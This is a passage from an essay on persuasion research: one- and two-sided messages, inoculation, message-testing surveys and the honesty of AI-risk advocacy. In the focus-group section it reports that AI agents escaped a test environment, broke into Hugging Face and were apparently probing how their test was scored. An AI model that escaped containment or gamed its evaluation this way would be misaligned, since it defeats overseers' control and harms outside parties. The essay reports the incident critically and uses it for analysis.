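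In an experiment, the psychologists Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield compared the effects of one-sided and two-sided versions of a radio talk. Schramm (1960), *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*, reprints their report. Both versions concluded that beating Japan would take at least two years after victory in Europe. The one-sided version lasted 15 minutes and covered the distances in the Pacific, Japan's stockpiles, the army it had not yet used and the determination of its people. The two-sided version kept all of this and added four minutes on American advantages, such as naval victories and Japan's shipping losses. It raised each advantage where relevant and argued that the war would still be long.

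Eight platoons heard each version at their weekly orientation meeting, and eight more heard neither. The men had already given their opinions about the war in what looked like an ordinary survey, and they answered some of the same questions again after the talk. The researchers could match both sets of answers for 625 men. For each version, they took the percentage of men who raised their estimate of the war's length by at least six months and subtracted the percentage who lowered it. They then subtracted the same figure for the men who had heard neither version.

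| Men | Net effect of one-sided talk | Net effect of two-sided talk |
|---|---|---|
| Expected a short war (under two years) | 36% | 48% |
| Expected a long war | 52% | 23% |
| Had not finished high school | 46% | 31% |
| Had finished high school | 35% | 49% |
| Not finished, expected a short war | 44% | 51% |
| Not finished, expected a long war | 64% | −3% |
| Finished, expected a short war | 30% | 44% |
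| Finished, expected a long war | 39% | 54% |

Overall, the two talks worked about equally well. The researchers concluded that giving both sides worked better on men who disagreed and on better-educated men, while giving one side worked better on less-educated men and on those who already agreed.

The last four rows suggest a narrower conclusion, because the one-sided talk did better in only one of the four groups, men who hadn't finished high school and already expected a long war. High-school graduates who already agreed moved more when they heard both sides. The exceptional group was also small. About a quarter of the men expected a long war and about half hadn't finished school, so perhaps 25 or 30 men in this group heard each talk. The researchers calculated that a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 100 times, but it would still be unwise to base a campaign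 on so few men. They suggest the result arose because some of these men had never thought about America's advantages until the two-sided talk mentioned them. If that's right, mentioning the other side is riskiest with supporters who have never heard it.

A flaw in the experiment also showed how the men reacted to a missing argument. Neither talk could mention that the Soviet Union might join the war against Japan, because the Army couldn't take a position on it. The subject was in the news, since the Soviets had announced less than a week before the talks that they wouldn't renew their non-aggression pact with Japan. When asked what was missing, 23% of the men who heard the two-sided talk wrote in Russia, compared with 13% of those who heard the one-sided talk. Among men who expected a short war and were counting on a lot of Russian help, only 37% thought the two-sided talk did a good job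 of giving the facts, compared with 53% for the one-sided talk.

The researchers warned that a message that seems to cover both sides may "boomerang" if it leaves out something important. The omission did make the two-sided talk less credible to these men, but that talk still changed slightly more of their estimates than the one-sided talk did (43% against 36%). An advocate who claims to give the full picture of AI but leaves out the benefit her listeners care about most might seem less honest than one who openly talks only about danger.

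Japan surrendered in August 1945, about three months after the war in Europe ended, so nearly every man whom either talk persuaded had moved further from the truth. This could happen without any dishonesty, because the talks used official information and most military experts agreed with the conclusion. As in the experiments on fear, the researchers measured only whether people moved towards the speaker's view, not whether that view was correct.

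### Answering an objection or just mentioning it

Many experimenters have since compared one-sided and two-sided messages. In 1991 Mike Allen published a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many experiments. He found that refutational messages persuaded people best, one-sided messages came next, and non-refutational messages came last. Daniel O'Keefe found the same order in a larger meta-analysis in 1999, and *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) summarises his results:

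- Across 42 studies, refutational messages were more persuasive than one-sided ones, with an average correlation of 0.08.
- Across 65 studies, non-refutational messages were less persuasive than one-sided ones, with an average correlation of −0.05.

A correlation of 0 would mean the choice made no difference. If about half of all listeners accept a message, a correlation of 0.08 means that roughly 54% would accept the refutational version and 46% the one-sided one. For non-refutational messages, about 47.5% would accept the version that mentions objections and 52.5% the version that doesn't. These differences are small, but a few percentage points might still matter to a campaign.

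The difference probably arises because mentioning an objection without answering it gives the audience a reason to disagree, while answering it shows them that the reason isn't good enough.

O'Keefe's 1999 study also found that admitting a drawback without answering it made advertisements more believable but no more persuasive. People expect advertisers to hide drawbacks, so an admission surprises them. An admission from a scientist may surprise them less, because they expect scientists to mention doubts.

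These averages may not predict how a particular campaign will do. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed the 107 studies together and found an average correlation of −0.002, because the gains from answering objections and the losses from merely mentioning them cancel out. Their prediction interval, the range in which the result of a similar new study would probably fall, ran from −0.28 to 0.27, so in any particular case either version might do much better than the other.

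They looked at 29 other choices that speakers make, such as whether to use humour or statistics. The prediction interval was entirely above zero for only two of the 30 choices. One was using a confusing phrase before making a request, and the other was giving more evidence, which had an average correlation of 0.23. An advocate with four spare minutes might do better to add evidence than to worry about whether the speech is two-sided. Evidence that answers an objection would also make the speech two-sided.

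According to the 2002 paper, people generally don't have to choose between arguing well and arguing persuasively. Answering objections, naming sources and spelling out the reasons for a conclusion are all good practice, and on average each makes a message slightly more persuasive. The exception is that someone with weak arguments has an incentive to discourage scrutiny, because the quality of arguments matters more when people examine a message closely.

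Benefits raise a problem that many objections don't, because an advocate may believe they are real. If she expects AI to help develop medicines, she can't honestly refute that claim, but she can answer people who might conclude that the law she wants would hold back this work. She could say, for example, that AI will probably help to cure diseases and that the law would leave most medical research alone. This message is refutational even though it fully concedes the benefit. She would need to check that what it says about the law is true.

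### Inoculation

Answering an objection may matter even more later, when somebody else raises it. The psychologist William McGuire compared a belief that nobody has challenged to a body that has never met a germ. McGuire (1961) explains the problem, and the rest of his theory follows from it:

1. People tend to avoid arguments against what they believe. They become confident but get no practice in defending their beliefs.
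2. Giving them more arguments in favour doesn't help much. They think the belief is obviously true, so they pay little attention.
3. A weak objection shows them that somebody could attack the belief, which gives them a reason to think about how to defend it. Hearing the objection answered shows them how.
4. When they later meet a stronger attack, they are better prepared.

McGuire's name for this was *inoculation*, after vaccines that use a weakened germ to prepare the body for a dangerous one.

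Suppose someone has heard only that AI might kill everybody. She then reads Andrew Ng's comparison of AI with nuclear power and learns that people have been too afraid of a technology before. She may decide the whole warning was a mistake. If the advocate had already discussed the comparison and explained how AI differs from a reactor, she would at least have a reply to consider. Covering both sides might not win more supporters at first, but it could keep more of them after they hear from opponents.

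Much of McGuire's work used beliefs that almost everyone shares, such as that people should brush their teeth. Hardly anybody has heard a good argument against brushing. But people have been arguing about AI in public for years, so many listeners have already met the main objections and formed opinions about them. Inoculation may do less for those listeners than it did for McGuire's participants.

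The method also works whether or not the belief is true. A company could use it to protect the belief that its products are safe, by quoting and answering the silliest warning it can find. An advocate could misuse it too. If she says that sceptics just think we can unplug the computer, her listeners will feel that they have heard the other side when they have heard only its worst argument, and they will be more confident than they should be. Answering the best objection is more honest, and if the advocate can't do it, she learns that her position may be weaker than she thought.

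### What good news did to support for regulation

Most of these experiments concern subjects other than AI. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested how Americans responded to good and bad news about AI's effect on the environment. The results cover 2,142 people, after inattentive participants were excluded.

One group read that AI could reduce energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, or by 40% if combined with energy-efficiency policies and low-carbon power. Another read that AI's demand for electricity could rival that of whole countries, and that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland does. In both groups, half the people read that the information came from a scientist and half that it came from the news, but the source made little difference. A control group read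 nothing.

Participants then answered on scales from −100 to 100. On average, the control group rated AI's effect on the environment as slightly positive (8.5) and clearly favoured stricter environmental regulation of AI companies (41.7).

| Outcome | Effect of good news | Effect of bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will help the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | −4.2 | +5.4 |
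| Support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Likelihood of using AI chatbots in future | −0.6 | −9.3 |

The paper's abstract lists lower support for regulation among the effects of good news, but the evidence for this is weaker than the abstract suggests. The p-value was 0.069, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and Brodeur and colleagues say in the body of the paper that the result isn't significant. They also used a one-sided test, which looks only for an effect in the predicted direction. A test for an effect in either direction would have given a p-value of about 0.14. When the good news came from a news article, support fell further and the p-value was below 0.05, but with so many comparisons this could be chance.

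If the effect is real, it is small. Good news made people much more optimistic about AI and the environment, but their support for regulation fell only from about 42 to about 37, which is still well in favour. Bad news changed beliefs more than good news did, but it raised support for regulation by only about five points. People apparently didn't think a technology had to be bad for the environment before governments should regulate it.

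The bad news also affected opinions on things it hadn't mentioned. People who had read about electricity expected AI to be worse for humanity, by 10.5 points, while the good news had no clear effect on this. An advocate who talks only about data centres may therefore change what people think about AI in general, which is the kind of overall impression that worries Richard Yetter Chappell. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that the two texts may have had different effects because the good news was about buildings and the bad news was about AI more broadly.

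Reading either text made people feel *less* informed about AI and the environment. The researchers think many participants hadn't had to reconcile AI's use of energy with its potential to save energy. Feeling less informed seems a healthy reaction to learning that a subject is more complicated than one thought, but a campaign that measured success by how informed people felt would count it as a failure.

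Nobody in the experiment read both texts, so it didn't test what happens when an advocate describes a danger and then admits a benefit. Most advocates have to choose whether to do that. The experiment was also about electricity, and people might react differently to news of a new cancer drug after a warning about extinction. Johanna Roniger's experiment didn't test this combination either, because its hopeful article was about progress in reducing the danger.

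### More trust and fewer supporters

Together, these results suggest that being honest about AI's benefits could earn an advocate more trust but less support. Suppose 100 people hear a warning that omits the benefits. Forty believe the advocate, and 36 of those support her law. Another 100 people hear a version that includes the benefits. Fifty believe her, but 15 of them decide that the law would give up too many of those benefits. That leaves 35 supporters, one fewer than in the first group, even though ten more people believe her.

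Based on those totals, a campaign manager would leave out the benefits. But if learning of a benefit would change a reasonable listener's mind about the law, an advocate who omits it has no good claim to her support. The 36 supporters may also be less reliable than the 35, who have already considered the benefits and decided to support the law anyway. Some of the 36 may drop their support as soon as an opponent mentions the benefits, which is bound to happen if the campaign lasts for years.

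The example could easily come out the other way. If the advocate answers the benefits well, she might keep 40 of the 50 who believe her and gain both trust and support. Research on refutational messages gives some reason to hope for this, but the differences are small and vary greatly between studies. To learn how her own audience will respond, an advocate should test both versions on people like them, and ask again after they have heard from the other side.

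### Amodei's essay on the benefits

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that some people had concluded he was a pessimist because he had talked much more about AI's risks than its benefits. He disagreed, and said he thought most people underestimated both how good AI could be and how bad its risks could be.

He concentrated on risks partly because he thought he could do more good that way. He expected market forces to produce many of the benefits whatever he said, whereas avoiding the dangers depended more on what people chose to do. He also thought that AI companies that talk a lot about benefits can sound like propagandists, and he disliked it when technologists talked like prophets leading people to salvation. He worried that descriptions of very powerful AI sound so much like science fiction that people don't take them seriously.

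He wrote about the benefits anyway because he thought people needed something to hope for as well as something to fear. The essay describes how, if things go well, AI might speed up research on diseases and mental illness, reduce poverty and support democracy.

His first reason makes sense as a guide to where to put effort, but it doesn't address what listeners will believe. Companies may develop new medicines without his encouragement, but people who have heard only his warnings can still come away thinking he expects AI to be mostly bad, and he says some did. Adding a sentence about the benefits to each warning would have taken little effort and might have prevented this.

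His worry about propaganda applies much more to him than to most advocates. When the head of an AI company praises AI, people may think he is selling it. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from such a company to warn people, so he could have mentioned AI's benefits in his thread with less risk of seeming to sell it. Admitting those benefits might even have made readers trust him more, as people trust an advertiser more for admitting a drawback.

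The essay is mostly about one side, and Amodei makes this clear. Grice would call this opting out, and it means a reader has no reason to take the essay as his whole view. But Amodei is relying on people to combine it with his warnings, and someone who sees a single quotation from either will get only half of what he thinks.

### Fear and hope in one film

*The AI Doc*, a 2026 documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, presents experts who fear AI and experts who are hopeful about it, one after the other. Some critics praised the film's balance, while others called it false balance.

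Hearing the two sides in sequence is different from hearing objections answered. In the Army's two-sided talk, the commentator raised each American advantage where it was relevant and said why it didn't change his conclusion. When experts take turns, viewers have to work out for themselves how the arguments relate. If a fearful expert says that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence and a hopeful one says that AI will cure diseases, both could be right, and neither has answered the other.

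People's own opinions also affect whether they think something is fair. In a later experiment by Hovland and Walter Weiss, which Schramm also reprints, Yale students read short articles on subjects such as atomic submarines. When an article appeared to come from a trusted source, students who already agreed with it judged the author fair to both sides in 78% of cases, compared with 58% for those who disagreed or had no opinion. The experiment was small, but it suggests that reviews of a film about AI may partly reflect what the reviewers already thought about AI.

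### When equal time misleads

The accusation of false balance has a more precise meaning, which comes from research on climate reporting, especially *Balance as Bias* (2004) by Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff. They found that leading American newspapers often gave the view that global warming was natural about as much attention as the view that humans were contributing to it, although scientists were far less divided. The reporters were following their profession's rule of quoting both sides, and their coverage could mislead readers even if every quotation was accurate.

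Equal time, one of the two things people mean by balance, can mislead more than leaving a side out. Suppose a reader treats the share of attention a view receives as the chance that it is true. If the evidence supports a view at 90%, an article that gives equal time leaves her at 50%, which is 40 points too low. An article that ignores the dissenters leaves her at 100%, only 10 points too high. If the evidence supports the view at 60%, equal time is off by 10 points and the one-sided article by 40. The errors are equal at 75%, and above that equal time misleads her more. Real readers don't turn attention into probabilities this neatly, but the direction of the error is probably right.

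By the same reasoning, if a film about AI gives equal time to people who expect catastrophe and people who don't, a viewer might conclude that the chance of catastrophe is about 50%. That could be several times too high to Evan Hubinger, whose estimate was more than 10%. It would seem much too low to someone who thinks catastrophe is almost certain, and absurd to someone who considers the danger imaginary. All three could accuse the film of false balance, for contradictory reasons.

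Climate reporters could have avoided the problem by finding out what most climate scientists had concluded. A film-maker can't settle the question about AI that way, because researchers disagree much more. But she can still describe the disagreement, for example by showing the median estimate of 5% from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. That figure doesn't prove the danger is 5%, but a viewer who saw it would be less likely to think the experts were split between certain doom and no danger at all.

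## Whether to lead with the danger that worries you most

Some campaigners who fear AI could cause human extinction now advise against opening with that danger. They would talk first about harms people already feel, such as lost jobs or chatbots that damage children, and raise extinction later or not at all. Others who share their fear think this is bad strategy, and a few call it lying.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues for starting with familiar harms. It notes that around 60% of people tell pollsters they are concerned about losing control of AI. Yet years of prominent warnings haven't produced a mass movement, and politicians can usually ignore a worry that doesn't affect how anybody votes. The paper therefore recommends building a movement around AI's effects on jobs and families, then using the movement's strength to win laws that also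 reduce the risk of catastrophe.

Its four writers work in or close to campaigning. Two are at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI. The others are at Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They know campaigning well, but they have also concluded that the world needs more of it. In a footnote they count themselves among the people moved to act by "early warnings of mortal danger", so they are recommending a different message from the one that persuaded them.

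### Eighteen messages compared

An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans tested which messages would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. It used three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent saw four of the 18 messages at a time, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. They did this 15 times, so each person saw each message a little over three times on average.

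Jobs scored highest, followed by children, where all three messages did about equally well. Weapons of mass destruction scored modestly. People more often picked the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk came last.

*From catastrophic to concrete*, a summary on the website of the think tank Centre for Future Generations, says that existential risk did worst "across all demographics". But in the paper's own results, existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups and came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

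Forcing people to choose is a good way to find out what they prefer, but it can make small differences look large. Suppose every respondent finds a message about jobs slightly more compelling than one about extinction. The jobs message will win whenever the two appear together and will score far higher, even if the extinction message would have persuaded nearly as many people on its own. Respondents also didn't have to sign or write anything. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but seldom connected them with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme might therefore produce fewer letters to politicians than its score suggests.

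Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. One of the mental health messages, about an AI therapist that made somebody doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the results for the whole theme. Without it, people would have picked mental health as best and worst about equally often. A poorly written message about extinction could have had a similar effect on that theme. Trippenbach and colleagues say others should test many more messages.

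Some evidence from Britain comes closer to measuring action. Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing* describes a plan by Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, to test whether different messages lead people to sign petitions or join groups. The lab ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in 2026. According to a supporter of starting with present harms, environmental damage scored highest on the lab's index of willingness to act, at 100, compared with 58 for jobs, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for extinction. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

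Extinction did badly in both countries, which makes it less likely that the American result was an accident of wording. Both studies therefore count against opening with extinction. But it's unclear what to open with instead, because jobs came first in one study and well behind the environment in the other.

### Why extinction might not move people

Trippenbach and colleagues propose three barriers. The first comes from terror management theory, which holds that people reminded of their own death defend themselves by avoiding the subject and clinging to what they already believe. On this account, a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* catches people's attention and then makes them want to dismiss it.

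The second barrier is that people underestimate exponential growth. If something doubles every four months, it doubles nine times in three years and ends up 512 times as large. Someone who expects it to keep growing by the same amount as in the first four months will expect it to end up only ten times as large. Forecasts in which AI systems speed up their own development can therefore feel absurd even to people who follow each step.

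The third is that people engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives. Most people have lost a job or know someone who has, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

All three effects come from research on other subjects, and the paper says it has no direct experimental evidence that they explain reactions to AI. The first effect also fits the paper's own findings poorly. Some of the stories that made people care most about AI and children were about teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Google searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until the press reported such deaths in August 2025. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which are also about death, did better than messages about existential risk too, so a reminder of death can't be enough to turn people away.

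The third barrier explains more. A parent can imagine losing a child and has no trouble believing that it happens. The paper gives a similar explanation for a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which changed public opinion by showing a nuclear war. It argues that viewers had seen photographs of Hiroshima and that millions still remembered cities burning in the Second World War.

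The paper recommends vivid stories partly because of the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example. It acknowledges that the death of Adam Raine, one of these teenagers, may lead people to think such deaths are more common than they are, but considers the stories useful for drawing attention to AI "regardless of how common they may be". A campaign can treat this exaggerated impression as an advantage, but it is a problem for anyone who wants the public to have an accurate picture. A message that moves from extinction to present harms is still unbalanced if it makes people overestimate those harms. An advocate can tell a family's story and give the number of known cases in the next sentence.

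### Coming to catastrophe by steps

Advocates can also start with familiar harms and then move on to the worst ones. Engagious, a firm that tests messages, describes an attempt to do this in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). It held two rounds of focus groups in July and August with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial while they listened to a script, so that researchers could see which passages they liked.

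Engagious found that a script could win over all four groups if it took its subjects in this order:

1. current problems, including jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy
2. an emerging problem, AI systems that break out of their test environments
3. future problems, in which people use AI to cause a catastrophe or control others, or AI threatens humanity by itself
4. remedies, such as government testing, compulsory reports of dangerous incidents and an emergency off switch

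The first version of the script included no real incident. It tried to persuade people that catastrophe was possible by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. According to Engagious, the future dangers came across as conjecture despite the famous names. An executive's warning gives listeners nothing they can examine, so it does little to persuade people who don't trust him.

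Between the two rounds, more details emerged about how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment in July and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the break-in. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like scaremongering now seemed plausible to them.

The new script also included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and focus group participants responded by naming films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*. The films apparently gave them something familiar to compare with a real event, although Trippenbach and colleagues had worried that such films make the subject seem unreal.

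An advocate who uses the break-in should be clear about what it is evidence of. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to have been trying to find out how their test was scored. The incident shows that AI agents can get out of a test and attack outsiders without being told to. That makes loss of control more believable, but it can't be used to judge whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 50%. A horrified listener may miss this distinction unless the advocate explains it.

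Engagious gives no scores and doesn't say how many people took part, and focus groups are usually small. In a group of 20 that splits evenly, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way, even if the participants are a random sample. People in a room also influence one another. And the break-in may not explain all of the improvement between rounds, because the second script also acknowledged Hollywood and replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users hadn't believed about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanizing.

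The tests provide even less evidence about which danger to raise first. Engagious expected from the start that it would need to begin with current problems, and it doesn't report trying a script that began with extinction. It did test a script by an imaginary optimist, and participants rejected many of its claims about health, food and the economy. But Engagious itself describes those arguments as weak, so participants might have rejected fewer claims from a better opponent.

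In the first round, participants supported the proposed remedies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. If that holds more widely, an advocate who wants only those remedies may not need to persuade anyone of the risk of extinction.

### What voters already support

A larger poll gives some support to that idea. For AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), pollsters asked 1,007 likely American voters in June to choose between pairs of policies for the most advanced AI:

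| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Compulsory safety standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

The ban would have lasted until research proved such systems safe. Most voters preferred it to no rules, but preferred standards to both. Democrats and Republicans had similar preferences.

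Voters also agreed with statements about losing control. Some 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and 82% said companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. These results are compatible with the low score for existential risk in the Seismic survey because the two surveys measured different things. Someone can agree that AI needs an off switch and still find a message about her job more compelling.

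The questions probably made support look stronger than it is. Few people will object to an off switch when nobody has told them what it would cost or how it would work. Another statement combined two claims, that the risk of losing control is serious and that Congress should make sure somebody addresses it. The 84% who agreed may include people who firmly believed only one of them. The respondents came from online panels that people choose to join, and the margin of error was 4.2 points.

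### The case for saying the worst first

Nate Soares thinks people who water down their message are making a grave mistake. In a 2025 post, published a few months before his book came out, he argues that people who understand the danger should say what they believe, "loudly and often", especially if they work in policy. MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* reproduces the post.

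One of his examples is a dinner with an elected official. Soares had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but their boldest warning was that future AIs might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that his worries were much bigger. He feared that AI systems would improve themselves until a superintelligence wiped everyone out, and he thought this could begin in as little as three years.

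Soares's other evidence is the praise he and Eliezer Yudkowsky collected for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said he had no time. Most people they had a slight personal connection to also responded well. Soares says that few of the celebrities he emailed out of the blue replied, and that most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment. Because he reports these responses along with the praise, readers can allow for some of the selection in who endorsed the book.

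The praise suggests serious people won't necessarily laugh at a blunt warning. But someone can admire a book without wanting the policy it recommends, and seven is a tiny sample. Several members of Congress praised the book in private but wouldn't do so in public, which suggests they still expected bluntness to hurt them.

He also discusses SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risks that the governor vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised its supporters to say openly that AI might cause extinction and to ask for much stronger rules. In his view, a bill that mainly asked companies for safety reports made no sense as a response to a threat to everyone's life, so politicians took it for an attempt to regulate an ordinary young industry. Some suspected that it would protect the big companies from competition. A friend who had helped write the bill concluded instead that a slightly weaker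 version might have passed. Soares concedes that the veto fits both explanations.

A commenter on his post asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been stronger, since the companies that lobbied against it surely wouldn't have. Soares replied that his advice might have made the bill less likely to pass but would have improved the public conversation. That is a reasonable aim, but someone who wants to pass a law this year has a different one. The same commenter thought we could learn from the dinner which beliefs officials are ready to hear, but little about how to express them. He also thought officials had become more receptive mainly because AI had improved.

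Soares and the Seismic researchers could both be right, because they studied different audiences. Soares spent an evening with an official who had already thought about superintelligence, and sent a whole book to a retired general. The survey respondents got a sentence or two about extinction, next to a sentence or two about their jobs. A campaigner could sensibly talk to such an official about extinction and open a leaflet with something else, as long as the two messages don't conflict.

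### Copying the speaker's confidence

Soares also offers an explanation of why cautious messages fail. People are good at noticing how a speaker feels about what he is saying, and they treat the subject accordingly. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A listener who is new to the subject can't easily tell whether a claim about superintelligence is reasonable, so she looks to the speaker for clues.
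2. If he seems ashamed of the claim, she takes it that sensible people find it strange. If he treats it as an obvious and serious matter, she is more likely to take it seriously herself.
3. When she reacts badly to his embarrassment, he decides that the public isn't ready to hear about extinction.
4. Next time he is even more embarrassed, or he talks about something else.

If this is right, many advocates think audiences rejected the idea of extinction, when the audiences were reacting to how the advocates presented it. The Seismic survey can't settle the matter, because its respondents read messages on a screen, with no speaker whose manner they could copy. Researchers could test the explanation by having an actor deliver the same words apologetically to some audiences and confidently to others.

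The explanation is plausible, but confidence helps people who are wrong as much as people who are right. One commenter warned against treating a belief as obvious when it isn't obvious to the audience. Soares answered that he doesn't want anybody to feign certainty, only to start from whatever they are sure of. Someone who can't decide whether the chance of extinction is 25% or 90% may still be certain that the race to build superintelligence is reckless, and Soares thinks she should say that instead of sounding unsure about everything. Another commenter, who largely disagrees with Soares about AI, supported this advice and thought it worked equally well for a milder position, such as that the danger is real and society should do more about it.

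But agreeing that the race is reckless doesn't settle what to ask for. A third commenter compared the call to stop to Iranian leftists' confident demand that the Shah's regime end. They had good reasons, but they didn't know what would replace it. Someone who puts the risk at 25% might fear that a badly designed halt would make things worse, in which case her hesitation would be an honest part of her view.

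Soares suggests asking sceptics what they know that the worried Nobel laureates and heads of AI companies don't. A commenter pointed out that some eminent researchers are worried and others aren't, and that many people can spot cherry-picking. The conservatives' reaction in the focus groups is another reason to doubt that appeals to authority will work on everyone.

### Whether silence is lying

Connor Leahy, who runs an AI company, and his co-writer Gabe go further than Soares. In *Lying is Cowardice, Not Strategy*, they describe people who privately think that work on artificial general intelligence should stop. These people believe a halt is politically impossible, so they campaign for something milder and avoid stating their real view for fear of losing influence. Leahy and Gabe say that hiding your beliefs "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things, is lying", whatever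 your intentions.

Their main example is responsible scaling policies, in which companies promise to take stronger precautions as their models become more capable. They accuse some safety researchers of praising these policies in public while keeping quiet about their belief that, in a saner world, all work on more capable models would stop.

Part of their complaint is that silence makes it harder for other advocates to speak. Suppose that 70 out of 100 safety researchers privately want a halt, but only 10 say so. A politician who asks around will conclude that those 10 are extremists, and the next researcher who thinks of speaking up will have more to lose. Each of the 60 silent researchers may be right that speaking alone would achieve little and damage her career. But if all 60 spoke at once, it would be clear that most safety researchers want a halt. Leahy and Gabe report that politicians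 and others have often told them they are in the minority, but give no figures for how many people privately agree with them.

The most popular reply to their post said they should have called this misleading, not lying. It also pointed out that campaigning for your second choice isn't dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as she doesn't hide her preference for $20.

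Much of the original complaint still holds even with that proviso. A researcher who says "I'd prefer a halt, but this policy is better than nothing" has misled nobody, but if she says only that the policy is a sensible middle way, and knows people will take this as her whole opinion, she has misled them even if she hasn't lied. Leahy and Gabe go too far when they also accuse such people of lying for personal gain. A researcher may keep quiet because she sincerely believes her influence will save lives.

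### One speech at a town meeting

Suppose a town council is deciding whether to allow a data centre, and an advocate called Ellen asks it to refuse the permit. She says the building will need a million gallons of water on a hot day, which the town can't spare, and the company is promising only forty permanent jobs. Her figures are correct, but she is campaigning because she thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone. Whether she is being honest depends partly on how her objections about water and jobs are related to her worry about extinction.

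Ellen may sincerely care about both. In that case, she would have come to talk about water even if she thought AI could never escape human control, and she will withdraw her objection about water if the company finds a way to cool the building without the town's supply. Her speech is honest as it stands because it gives one of her real reasons, the one the council can act on.

She may instead believe that the water shortage is a good reason to refuse the permit, but not one that would have brought her to the meeting. She came because she fears extinction, which she doesn't mention. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, has described doing something similar. In public he tended to defend openly available AI models as good for innovation, but he told a podcast interviewer that his deeper motive was the fear that a few companies would become too powerful. He believed both arguments and used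 the one he thought would make sense to people at the time.

Silence of this kind does little harm if the council only needs Ellen's facts, because the reservoir holds the same amount of water whatever her motives are. Some planning meetings consider only matters such as water, noise and traffic, and everybody there understands that speakers may have other reasons for objecting. The silence matters more if people rely on her judgement. A neighbour who asks "Would you be happy if they fixed the water?" wants to know whether a compromise is possible. Ellen would be lying if she said yes, and misleading him if she avoided the question by talking about pipes.

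In the last case, water is a pretext. Ellen would oppose the building even if it used no water, and she chose the subject because her neighbours care about it. When she says "Please refuse the permit", she lets them think she is objecting because of the shortage. If the company spends a year designing a dry cooling system, she will complain about noise, and then about electricity. Each complaint may be true, but the town will be trying to solve problems that were never her reason for objecting.

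| Ellen's position | If the company solves the water problem | What her neighbours get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cares about both | She drops that objection | Little, if she answers questions openly |
| Silent about her main reason | She still wants the permit refused | How much water matters to her |
| Uses water as a pretext | She finds another objection | What would satisfy her |

Ellen's neighbours may also want a different outcome than she does. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 57% of voters would ban a local data centre if the alternative was one whose AI systems faced no special rules. When the alternative came with safety standards and help for workers, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose the regulated data centre. Many people in the room might therefore prefer a compromise. If they follow Ellen because they think she also prefers one, she is using their support for a ban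 they don't want.

She could avoid nearly all of this by adding two sentences: "My biggest worry is what companies will train in buildings like this. You may not share it, and the water problem is real either way." Some people might then dismiss her as a crank and ignore what she said about water, which would be unfair to her. But she could still open with water and spend most of her time on it without hiding her biggest worry.

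### When the remedy falls short

The same distinctions apply to a national campaign about jobs. An advocate who fears extinction can honestly lead it if she believes what she says about jobs and wants to protect workers. To check her motives, she could imagine a law that guaranteed good work for everyone who lost a job to AI but did nothing about superintelligence. If she would welcome it as a real, though partial, success, she cares about jobs, but if she would be annoyed that it had reduced political pressure, jobs were probably a pretext.

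The strategy in the Seismic paper has this difficulty. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about chatbots and suicide will lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, which could also help to prevent a catastrophe. They warn that a campaign could instead stall at measures such as parental controls, which might "pacify public concern" without building the institutions they want. But a parent who joined the campaign to protect her son might want only good parental controls, and once she had them she might no longer share the organisers' aims.

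Organisations that put present harms first don't have this problem. An activist quoted in AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy* wants people to see AI as an issue "affecting people's material lives". For someone who cares most about those lives, a law that improves them is the goal.

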